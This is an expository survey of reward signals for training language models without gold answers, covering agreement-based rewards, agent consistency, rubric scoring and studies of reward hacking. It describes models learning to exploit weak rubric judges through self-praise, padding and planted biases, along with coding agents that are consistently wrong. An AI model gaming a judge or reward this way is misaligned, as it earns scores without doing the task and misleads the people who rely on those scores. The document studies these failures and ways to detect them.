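In the problem about points in a square, EMPO's rewards would be 0.5 for answering 17, 0.3 for 25 and 0.2 for 37. These give advantages of about +0.96, −0.64 and −1.44, compared with +1, −1 and −1 from a plain vote. EMPO still favours the wrong answer, 17, but it penalises the correct answer, 25, less than the rarer wrong answer, 37.

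The method takes its name from semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where p is each cluster's share. It is zero when all the answers agree. Zhang and colleagues train only on questions with moderate semantic entropy. They exclude high values because the answers are unreliable, and low values partly because a model could exploit the reward by growing more confident in a common wrong answer.

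EMPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 32.1% to 50.1%. Training with gold labels raised it to 54.5%. But the untrained model scored 46.8% with five worked examples in its prompt, so much of the gain may have come from learning how to present an answer. The training questions also had reference answers, which EMPO didn't use. The experiment therefore tested EMPO on questions whose answers can be worded in different ways, not on tasks with many good answers.

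Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, tested EMPO's reward on mathematics and open-ended requests, with a separate training run for each. The reward raised Qwen3-4B's mathematics average from 64.5 to 71.5. On WildBench, a set of varied requests from real users, the overall score fell from 29.9 to 29.2. The score for creative writing did not change, and the score for information and advice fell from 48.7 to 45.7. This is weak evidence that the reward does harm, because the overall drop is small, automated judges assign the WildBench scores, and the paper proposes a competing method. But the results suggest that the gains in mathematics don't extend to open-ended work.

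*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) extends clustering to agents that work over several turns. It groups sampled outcomes by meaning and rewards each turn according to how it changes the chances of reaching those groups. If most attempts end in the same wrong outcome, the method could reward the early mistake that leads there.

### Degrees of similarity

Two good translations seldom mean exactly the same thing, so strict equivalence would leave many of them alone in their clusters. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, measure degrees of similarity instead. They sample 64 responses and convert each into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together. A clustering program finds dense groups of vectors, and the researchers keep only the largest group, C. Each response in it then gets a score based on its similarity to the others:

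$$S(a_j) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{k \neq j} \cos(e_j, e_k)$$

where e is a response's vector. The response with the highest score becomes the preferred one in a training pair, and the response with the lowest score becomes the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for learning from such pairs, then makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other.

Jiang and colleagues discard every response outside the largest group before the vote, because outliers can distort it. This removes garbled text, but it also removes unusually good responses.

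The experiments tested semantic voting on translation into English and on summaries, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most scores improved, but by very different amounts. On German-to-English translation, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's BLEU score rose from 16.4 to 20.2, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rose only from 20.2 to 20.8. Semantic voting was steadier than a reward based on the model's own confidence, which worked better for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model (10.5 against 8.7) but reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's score to zero. BLEU compares a translation with a reference text, so these experiments also had an outside standard.

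*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) uses similarity between responses to select one, without training the model. It compares two responses by their single words, two-word sequences and three-word sequences. For each length, it divides the number of sequences found in both responses by the number found in either, then adds the three fractions, so identical responses score 3.

ModeX treats the responses as points joined by links whose strength is the similarity between them. It looks for a way to split the points into two groups by cutting mostly weak links. It accepts a split if the combined strength of the cut links is less than 80% of the total link strength of the points in the group where that total is smaller. It then keeps the group with more responses and tries to split it again. When it finds no acceptable split, it returns the response with the greatest total similarity to the rest.

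With 16 responses from a Qwen model, ModeX scored 78.0% on MATH-500, compared with 71.0% for a single response. Choosing the response to which the Qwen model assigned the highest probability also scored 78.0%, so comparing the responses with each other gave no further improvement. Choosing with a reward model, a separate model trained to score responses, raised the result to 82.0%. The gap was larger with a Llama model, where the reward model reached 63.0% and ModeX 49.3%. On summaries, ModeX scored slightly higher than the reward model. Choi and Li assume that good responses resemble each other and that mistakes are outliers, which is less plausible when a task has many good answers.

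### Comparing what agents do

An agent's final message is often a poor basis for measuring agreement between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes repeated runs of tool-calling agents on identical requests. Their final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the agents had called the same tools in the same order.

The alternative is to compare the actions. A program records each run's actions in order and counts the distinct sequences. Ten runs with two distinct sequences are more consistent than ten runs with five. This avoids judging what a text means, but the result depends on what the program records. Two runs may call the same flight-search tool with different dates, and a record of tool names alone would miss the difference.

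A strict comparison can also exaggerate disagreement. Princeton University's *Key Findings* on agent reliability describe agents that choose similar kinds of action on each run but vary the order. The order is sometimes irrelevant, as when an agent reads two documents before it answers, but it matters if an agent deletes a file before copying it.

### Ten good plans and three copies of a generic one

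Suppose a clinic gives an agent its records and asks for a plan to reduce missed appointments. Ten of thirteen sampled plans are sound, each different and each based on something in the records. One adds evening hours for shift workers, and another moves appointments to fit the bus timetable. The other three are copies of a generic plan to send everyone a reminder.

The generic plan wins with three votes, while the other ten plans get one each. Self-consistency is 3/13, or 0.23. A plan picked at random from the samples would be specific 77% of the time, so voting is worse than random choice at finding a plan that uses the records. More samples wouldn't help as long as the generic plan remains the most common answer.

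If the vote is the reward, each copy of the generic plan gets an advantage of +1.83 and each specific plan gets −0.55. EMPO would give rewards of 3/13 and 1/13 instead of 1 and 0, but GRPO rescales them to the same advantages.

Semantic voting could make matters worse. If the specific plans are different enough from each other, the three copies form the largest group, and the method discards everything else. It would then train the model to prefer one copy of the generic plan to another. ModeX's choice depends on its cuts. If a cut separates the three copies from the ten plans, ModeX keeps the ten because they outnumber the copies. If the copies remain after the cuts, one of them scores highest by a wide margin because it matches the other two perfectly.

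When several answers are good, agreement measures how conventional an answer is. The usual approach is often right for routine work, and sending reminders may be a reasonable plan, but the vote doesn't measure whether it suits this clinic.

Scoring responses with a second model may not solve this problem. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) call rewards based on a model's own outputs "inapplicable or poorly suited" to open-ended instructions. They instead reward a response by the average log-probability that a separate model assigns to it. A policy can't raise this reward merely by making its own outputs agree. But the reward is highest for text that is predictable to the other model, so it may also favour the reminders.

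In self-play, low self-consistency can also rule out a task. Agent0 discards tasks that score below 0.25, so it would reject the clinic's request as too hard even though most of the attempts were good. Yu and colleagues expect question writers in open-ended self-play generally to drift in a similar way, towards tidy, familiar tasks and away from unusual and demanding ones.

### Errors in the matching rule

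A rule for deciding whether two texts match can be wrong. For example, ModeX's measure gives "Delete the old records after the backup finishes" a similarity of 1.64 out of 3 to "Delete the old records before the backup finishes", but only 0.68 to "Once the backup finishes, remove outdated records". It rates the dangerous instruction as closer to the original than the harmless paraphrase is. An embedding model or a language model might avoid this mistake, but someone would have to check a sample of its decisions to know how often it makes others.

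Even short factual answers can be hard to score by matching text. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested agents on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6% when an answer had to match the gold label exactly, and 81.5% under a looser rule that accepted an answer if it contained the gold label or was contained in it. The looser rule still rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the gold label was "Pasek & Paul", and it would accept "Lyon, not Paris" if the right answer were Paris.

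These errors matter more in training, because the policy can learn to exploit them. If the rule matches vague answers more often than precise ones, a policy could get a high reward by answering every question vaguely, much as it did in mathematics by answering 0.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Agreement can still help people decide which outputs to distrust. Mehta had four models each answer 200 HotpotQA questions ten times. The models could search for articles, read them and submit an answer. On questions where a model's ten runs followed at most two distinct action sequences, accuracy was 82% to 87%, depending on the model. Where they followed four or more, it was 41% to 65%.

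Mehta then compared two uses of agreement among three runs. One takes the majority answer, and the other answers only if all three runs agree:

| Model | Accuracy of a single run | Accuracy of a vote among three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered when all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
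| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting hardly helped. Mehta attributes this to early wrong steps, which commit an agent to a wrong path and often lead different runs to the same mistake. Withholding an answer when the runs disagreed worked much better for three of the models, although it left roughly 40% to 45% of the questions unanswered, but hardly helped Gemini. Depending on the model, the runs were consistent but wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions.

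Hard questions produce both varied runs and wrong answers, which explains some of the link between consistency and accuracy. Even among the easiest questions, consistent runs were more accurate by 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, but not for Claude. Disagreement between runs was still a better sign of failure than the agents' stated confidence. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection of failures, disagreement scored 0.65 to 0.74 for the three models tested, while stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55.

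All these questions had gold labels, which Mehta needed to measure accuracy at each level of agreement. Each also had only one right answer, so two answers that really differed couldn't both be right, whereas the clinic's agent can disagree with itself thirteen times without making a mistake. Even within HotpotQA, the relation between agreement and accuracy varied with the type of question. Llama was slightly more accurate on questions that compare two things than on questions that link facts in a chain (80.0% against 75.7%), but its answers to them were less consistent (62.4% against 76.6%). There were only 21 comparison questions, but the result is a reason to doubt that a threshold set on one kind of task will suit another.

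On tasks without checkable answers, low agreement is best treated as a reason to investigate the cause, which may be an unclear request, for example. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ambiguous instructions reduced agreement on the details of tool calls by 28%, a larger effect than the choice of model had.

### Agents that fail the same way every time

High agreement is harder to interpret, as Mehta showed with coding agents in *Confident and Wrong* (2026), first released in March 2026 as *Consistency Amplifies*. Four models each tried to fix 50 real software bugs, with five runs per bug. The projects' own tests determined whether a submitted change, or patch, worked:

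| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs whose patch passed the tests | Bugs with a patch on all five runs and no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Without the tests, GPT-5 would have looked dependable. One of the bugs was in Astropy, an astronomy library that silently converted a certain kind of data when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was a four-line change that removed the conversion. Both Claude and GPT-5 misread the task as adding a warning while leaving the behaviour unchanged, and all ten of their patches failed. Claude spent 30 to 50 steps in every run, while GPT-5 submitted its patch in seven.

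All four models failed on eight of the 50 bugs in every run. On seven bugs, at least three of the models submitted a failing patch all five times. Checking for agreement between models from different companies would therefore not have exposed the error.

Mehta overstates the evidence by describing the wrong patches for a bug as nearly identical. Direct overlap in their text was only 0.18 to 0.39. Their average similarity in meaning was 0.80 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.48 to 0.57 for patches to different bugs, but any two patches for one bug are likely to edit the same code. The Astropy case is more convincing because the shared misreading is clear.

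A monitor could also rate the same runs as consistent or inconsistent, depending on what it compares. Mehta measured consistency in the number of steps, the commands and the finished patches, and found that consistency in step counts had almost no correlation with the other two measures. Claude had the steadiest step counts of the four models but the least similar patches.

Simple instructions didn't fix the misreadings. When Mehta told the agents to explain the bug before editing any code, Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. In another experiment, Mehta applied the correct fix in advance so the agents had nothing to repair, but every model still edited the code in most of its runs.

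Only the tests exposed these failures, and Mehta notes that people who deploy coding agents rarely have a trustworthy test for each fix. The same problem arises in training, where researchers saw accuracy collapse on mathematics only because they had gold labels. A model rewarded for agreement among its plans or essays could deteriorate in the same way, and nobody would notice until someone outside the training loop judged its work.

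### Research that the original authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues obtained such an outside judgement for AI research. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission and gave scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

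The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the original authors', but they failed in what they did next. In one project, an agent was asked to find a way to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. It tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

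Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same kinds of failure. Someone using agreement between runs as a check could have mistaken these shared failures for confirmation.

The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Their grades aren't gold labels either, since NeurIPS committees often disagree. But the graders had spent months on these questions, and neither decision was close.

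The agents also had access to AI reviewers. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The agents' own reviewing procedure was much stricter. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the experts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't establish the procedure's accuracy, though it looks promising as a substitute for expert judgement. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

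## How rubric scores work as a reward and how models exploit them

Good answers to an open-ended task may be worded very differently but share features that a reader can check one at a time. When an agent wrote plans to reduce a clinic's missed appointments, voting favoured three copies of a generic plan over ten different good ones. A criterion such as "bases at least one measure on the clinic's records" would credit all ten good plans and none of the copies. A rubric is a weighted list of such criteria, and a judge (some papers say "verifier") is a model that decides whether a response meets each one. The score doesn't depend on how many other samples agree, so a good answer can earn a high reward even if only one sample gives it.

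### One medical question and seven criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI models and reference answers to write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using the rubric scores as the reward.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction. The reference answer is only about 150 mEq at first, because overcorrection can cause harm.

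The table applies the rubric for this question to two invented responses. Response A works through the formula and recommends giving all 780 mEq in four hours. Response B recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of giving more, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Response A, careful judge | Response A, careless judge | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for a full correction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
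| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recognises severe acidosis that needs cautious treatment | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
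| Score | | 8/23 = 0.35 | 13/23 = 0.57 | 10/23 = 0.43 |

The last criterion describes a fault, so a response earns its weight by avoiding it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion k, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. When every criterion describes something desirable, this reduces to the version in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which divides the weight of the criteria met by the total weight. A checkable task is the special case with a single criterion, such as a match with the gold label.

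The careful judge scores response B higher than response A. The careless judge overlooks half of each of two criteria. A shows the steps but doesn't note the lower dose, and it identifies severe acidosis but not the need for caution. The careless judge still gives A credit for both criteria, and those five extra points put it ahead of B. Training on these scores would favour a dose five times the recommended one.

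Rubrics have advantages over a judge's single overall mark, because people can read them, correct them and see which criterion earned the points. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped judges of every size prefer a practitioner-approved answer to an altered copy, and helped small judges most. Their best rubric method achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA over training on a judge's direct mark from 1 to 10. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

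The best method showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark, instead of adding up the weights. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge both in training and in the HealthBench test, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA is more reliable because GPQA has an answer key.

### Judge error and rubric omission

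A rubric score can mislead in two ways. In judge error, the judge misapplies a criterion, as the careless judge did with response A. In rubric omission, the judge applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric leaves out something that matters. For example, a response that met all seven criteria but invented a drug interaction would still score 1.

A more accurate judge would still give the invented drug interaction full marks. Mahmoud and colleagues used two comparisons to separate judge error from omissions in the rubric. They measured judge error by changing the judge while keeping the responses and rubrics the same, and looked for omissions by removing the rubric while keeping the same judges.

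### Training with a weak and a strong judge

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, as a strong judge. The two runs were otherwise identical. A panel of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the responses for evaluation but was not used in training.

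Every 25 steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

A false pass is a judge's acceptance of something that doesn't meet the standard, here the panel's verdict. The exploitation rate measures how much of what the model has just learned to earn consists of false passes. The first two columns of figures below come from the untrained model's responses, with the panel's majority as the standard:

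| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel | False passes among all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

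The weak judge agrees with the panel on 83% of verdicts, but most of its verdicts are easy rejections, so it can still be wrong about many of the criteria it passes. By the panel's marking, the untrained model earned only about 25% of the available weight in medicine, or roughly 25 out of every 100 criteria. The weak judge missed about 7 of those 25 and passed about 10 others, so about 10 of its 28 passes (36%) were false. The same calculation gives about 18% for the strong judge. Both figures are close to the exploitation rates near the start of training, after which only the weak judge's rate rose.

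Training with the weak judge improved the model for a while. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's own score kept rising. On HealthBench, which was graded by another model, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. Scores also rose and then fell under majority voting, but the declines with the weak judge were far milder than those collapses.

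More capable policies had the same problem. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rate under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. *MetaRubric* (2026) also found, with newer judges, that training reward rose while scores from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell.

Because the panel is made up of models, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts. They scored each judge by macro-F1, which averages its accuracy at identifying passes and at identifying failures, with a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored just over 80 in both fields, and the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

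The strong judge was about as accurate as the panel by the experts' standard, and some of the false passes counted against it may be the panel's mistakes. The three models could also share errors, and requiring them to agree did not bring their rejections noticeably closer to the experts'. The evidence against the weak judge is stronger, because it was less accurate by both standards and the decline also appeared on HealthBench. But each setting had only one training run, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

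### Three kinds of false pass

To find out why judges gave false passes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the mistake in each of 53,447 cases and sorted the descriptions into three groups. The recorded descriptions leave out the subject matter, so the last column illustrates each group with the bicarbonate question.

| Kind of mistake | Share | A recorded case | On the bicarbonate question |
|---|---|---|---|
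| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion required three items, each with an explanation, and the judge accepted several examples without explanations | The response shows the steps to 780 mEq but never notes the lower dose |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The response made a recommendation but didn't explain why it was necessary | The response recommends 150 mEq, and the judge assumes that it has explained the partial correction |
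| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The judge accepted a related concept in place of the one required | The response warns about acidosis, and the judge counts this as a warning about overcorrection |

The judges were instructed to pass a criterion only if the response met every part of it, but their most common mistake was overlooking one of several required parts, which accounted for 32.9% of cases. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false passes as the strong judge, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same for both, in both fields and throughout training.

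This consistency could make the mistakes more harmful, because errors in the same direction add up across prompts, as they do with majority votes. If judges routinely accept a mention of the right topic in place of the required claim, a model can raise its score on thousands of prompts by mentioning many topics briefly. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't measure whether the errors share a direction across prompts, so this is an inference.

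*MetaRubric* focuses on an extreme case where a judge gives credit for information or an action that is entirely missing from the response. It calls this vacuous credit and subtracts it from the reward, leaving credit for other criteria unchanged. The correction therefore doesn't apply when a response contains part of what a criterion requires.

### A stopping signal from the model's own probabilities

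Marking every checkpoint with three large models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which measures how far the model has learned to write as if it had been given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the model's prompt and sample ten responses to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the model finds each response with the rubric in the prompt, and how probable it finds the same response without it. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

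$$\Delta = \text{mean}\bigl(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\bigr)$$

Suppose the average is −0.4 with the rubric and −0.7 without it, a gap of −0.3. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.5, the gap narrows to −0.1. At a gap of zero, including the rubric would no longer change the probability the model assigns to these responses.

Responses that a model writes while seeing the rubric make a good target. In medicine, the panel scored the untrained model's responses at 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. After training with the weak judge, the model never scored above 0.38 without seeing the rubric.

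The gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 in all four runs. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, but the judge gave the final checkpoints the highest scores. In medicine, the gap and the panel's score peaked at the same step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and 75 steps apart for the 32-billion-parameter model. Longer responses don't explain the pattern, because length grew most in the runs where the gap stopped narrowing.

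The signal measures progress only towards what the rubric describes, so it can miss other changes in quality. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but the panel, judging without a rubric, rated the trained model worse than the original.

### When the rubric leaves something out

The same three panel models compared responses from the original and trained models in that run. With the rubric in front of them, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

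| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mainly reward answers for what they include. The researchers used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to being correct or avoiding something undesirable. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer might go wrong.

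During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The number of false claims also rose. As responses to a question met more inclusion criteria, they made more claims in total and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims barely changed. Much of the loss in factual correctness may therefore come from the trained model writing more, not from each claim becoming less reliable. Readers still encounter more errors, and a rubric that mostly rewards additions puts little weight on avoiding them.

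In the comparison without a rubric, the judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate response. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it probably favoured the original model. The check against human experts covered individual criteria but not these overall preferences, so the 78.4% measures only what model judges preferred under these instructions.

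HealthBench gives some support to the explanation. Its criteria are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on correctness and avoidance, and judges without a rubric recorded a much smaller decline on its questions, from 4.64 to 4.41 overall. But the trained model's official HealthBench score rose by about ten percentage points in the same run. A model's score can therefore rise even on a benchmark with criteria written by physicians, while judges without a rubric rate its answers slightly lower.

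Training with a stronger judge reduced the decline in quality but didn't prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics with different weights, so they haven't shown that the rubrics' emphasis on inclusion caused the decline.

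*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to a causal test by changing how the reward combines the criteria. In a weighted sum, a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. On the bicarbonate question, a response that missed only the recommended dose would still score 18/23, or 0.78. Training on such sums made medical answers cover more, but their appropriateness fell below the untrained model's when measured on physicians' criteria that training hadn't used.

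*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses the decline by grouping criteria into dimensions and requiring all the criteria in a dimension to be met together. This improved appropriateness without reducing coverage. In medicine and dialogue, changing only how the criteria were combined was enough to affect the decline, while in science their wording also mattered.

Rubrics can also reward the wrong behaviour. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written rubrics on questions that the available evidence can't answer. In one example, a response that asserted a definite probability of 0.0% scored 64 points more than an honest response. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a user who summarises an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help with the language. A rubric based on the literal request would reward vocabulary lists for beginners. To avoid this, the paper's rubric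 writers first restate what the user wants and why.

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Someone or something still has to notice what a rubric is missing, which may be especially hard when the model being trained writes it.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, researchers can't easily tell when a model began to exploit its judge, or which of the judge's preferences it found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a preference of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

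$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score between 0 and 1. The bonus b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.5, a response worth 0.6 earns 1.1 if it has the feature, more than a response worth 0.9 without it. Because the training program records the two parts separately, researchers can see when the model starts to earn the bonus at the expense of the task.

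They planted four preferences, one per run, and trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and the instruction-following tasks in VerInstruct. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were a friendly tone on VerInstruct and a fixed format on HealthBench, probably because responses with those features were rare.

The table gives the step at which exploitation began, defined as when the gap between the two rewards had widened and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. The last two columns compare the trained models on a benchmark for the same kind of task (IFBench for VerInstruct).

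| Training prompts | Planted preference | Start of exploitation | Benchmark score without the bias | Benchmark score with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | Step 116 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | Step 301 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Friendly closing phrases | Step 68 | 47.4 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | Step 91 | 47.4 | 44.4 |
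| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 47.4 | 36.1 |

Self-praise, such as a closing remark that the response meets all the user's needs, did the most damage and appeared last, so a short trial run would have missed it. In the first 60 steps, responses with self-praise were less likely to succeed at the task, so training did little to reinforce it. Friendly phrases and particular words were about as common in good responses as in bad ones, and the model adopted them sooner. This pattern is plausible, but six runs are too few to establish it.

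Once a habit appeared, it spread faster if the model could produce it easily. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each habit directly, it succeeded at least 95% of the time with words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the three-part format. The format also spread most slowly.

Other benchmarks could miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general test judged by a model, the VerInstruct model with the self-praise habit scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may share some of the preferences the model had learned to satisfy.

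They also used the six runs to test a detection agent. It reads a log of prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards, but can't see how much of each reward came from the bonus. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears, and narrows down when it became common. With its best underlying model, the agent's estimates were off by 20 steps on average, compared with averages of 33 to 70 steps for general coding agents given the same logs. A simpler monitor that examined a fixed sample of responses missed three of the six cases.

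The agent sometimes found roughly the right time but gave the wrong reason. In the HealthBench run that rewarded friendly phrases, for example, it blamed padding. It also examined the logs after training had finished, and all six contained exploitation, so the test doesn't show whether it would detect exploitation in time or how often it would wrongly flag a run without any. Accidental biases may also be harder to spot than a large bonus for an obvious feature.

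### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) try to prevent exploitation instead of detecting it. They argue that a fixed rubric gives the model a stable target. If opening every answer with a bulleted summary satisfies the "well-organized" criterion, training reinforces that habit at every step, on every prompt with a similar one.

Their remedy is to leave out a random share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, each time they calculate the reward. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, the reward becomes

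$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, since otherwise GRPO would compare scores based on different criteria. At least three criteria always remain, and the selection is redrawn at the next step. The judge marks the whole rubric anyway, so the method requires no extra calls.

On average, dropout doesn't change which responses training favours. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a response's lead over its group is the sum of $w_k\delta_k$, where $\delta_k$ is its result on criterion k minus the group average. Dropping each criterion with probability f multiplies the expected lead by 1 − f for every response, and adds noise with variance

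$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two responses each lead by 4 points, one on a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. A shortcut that satisfies one heavy criterion therefore gets a less dependable reward than a response that is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation of their results.

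They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on HealthBench-Hard or on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the responses as a stronger judge. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 percentage points from its peak. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter models:

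| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: false passes | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
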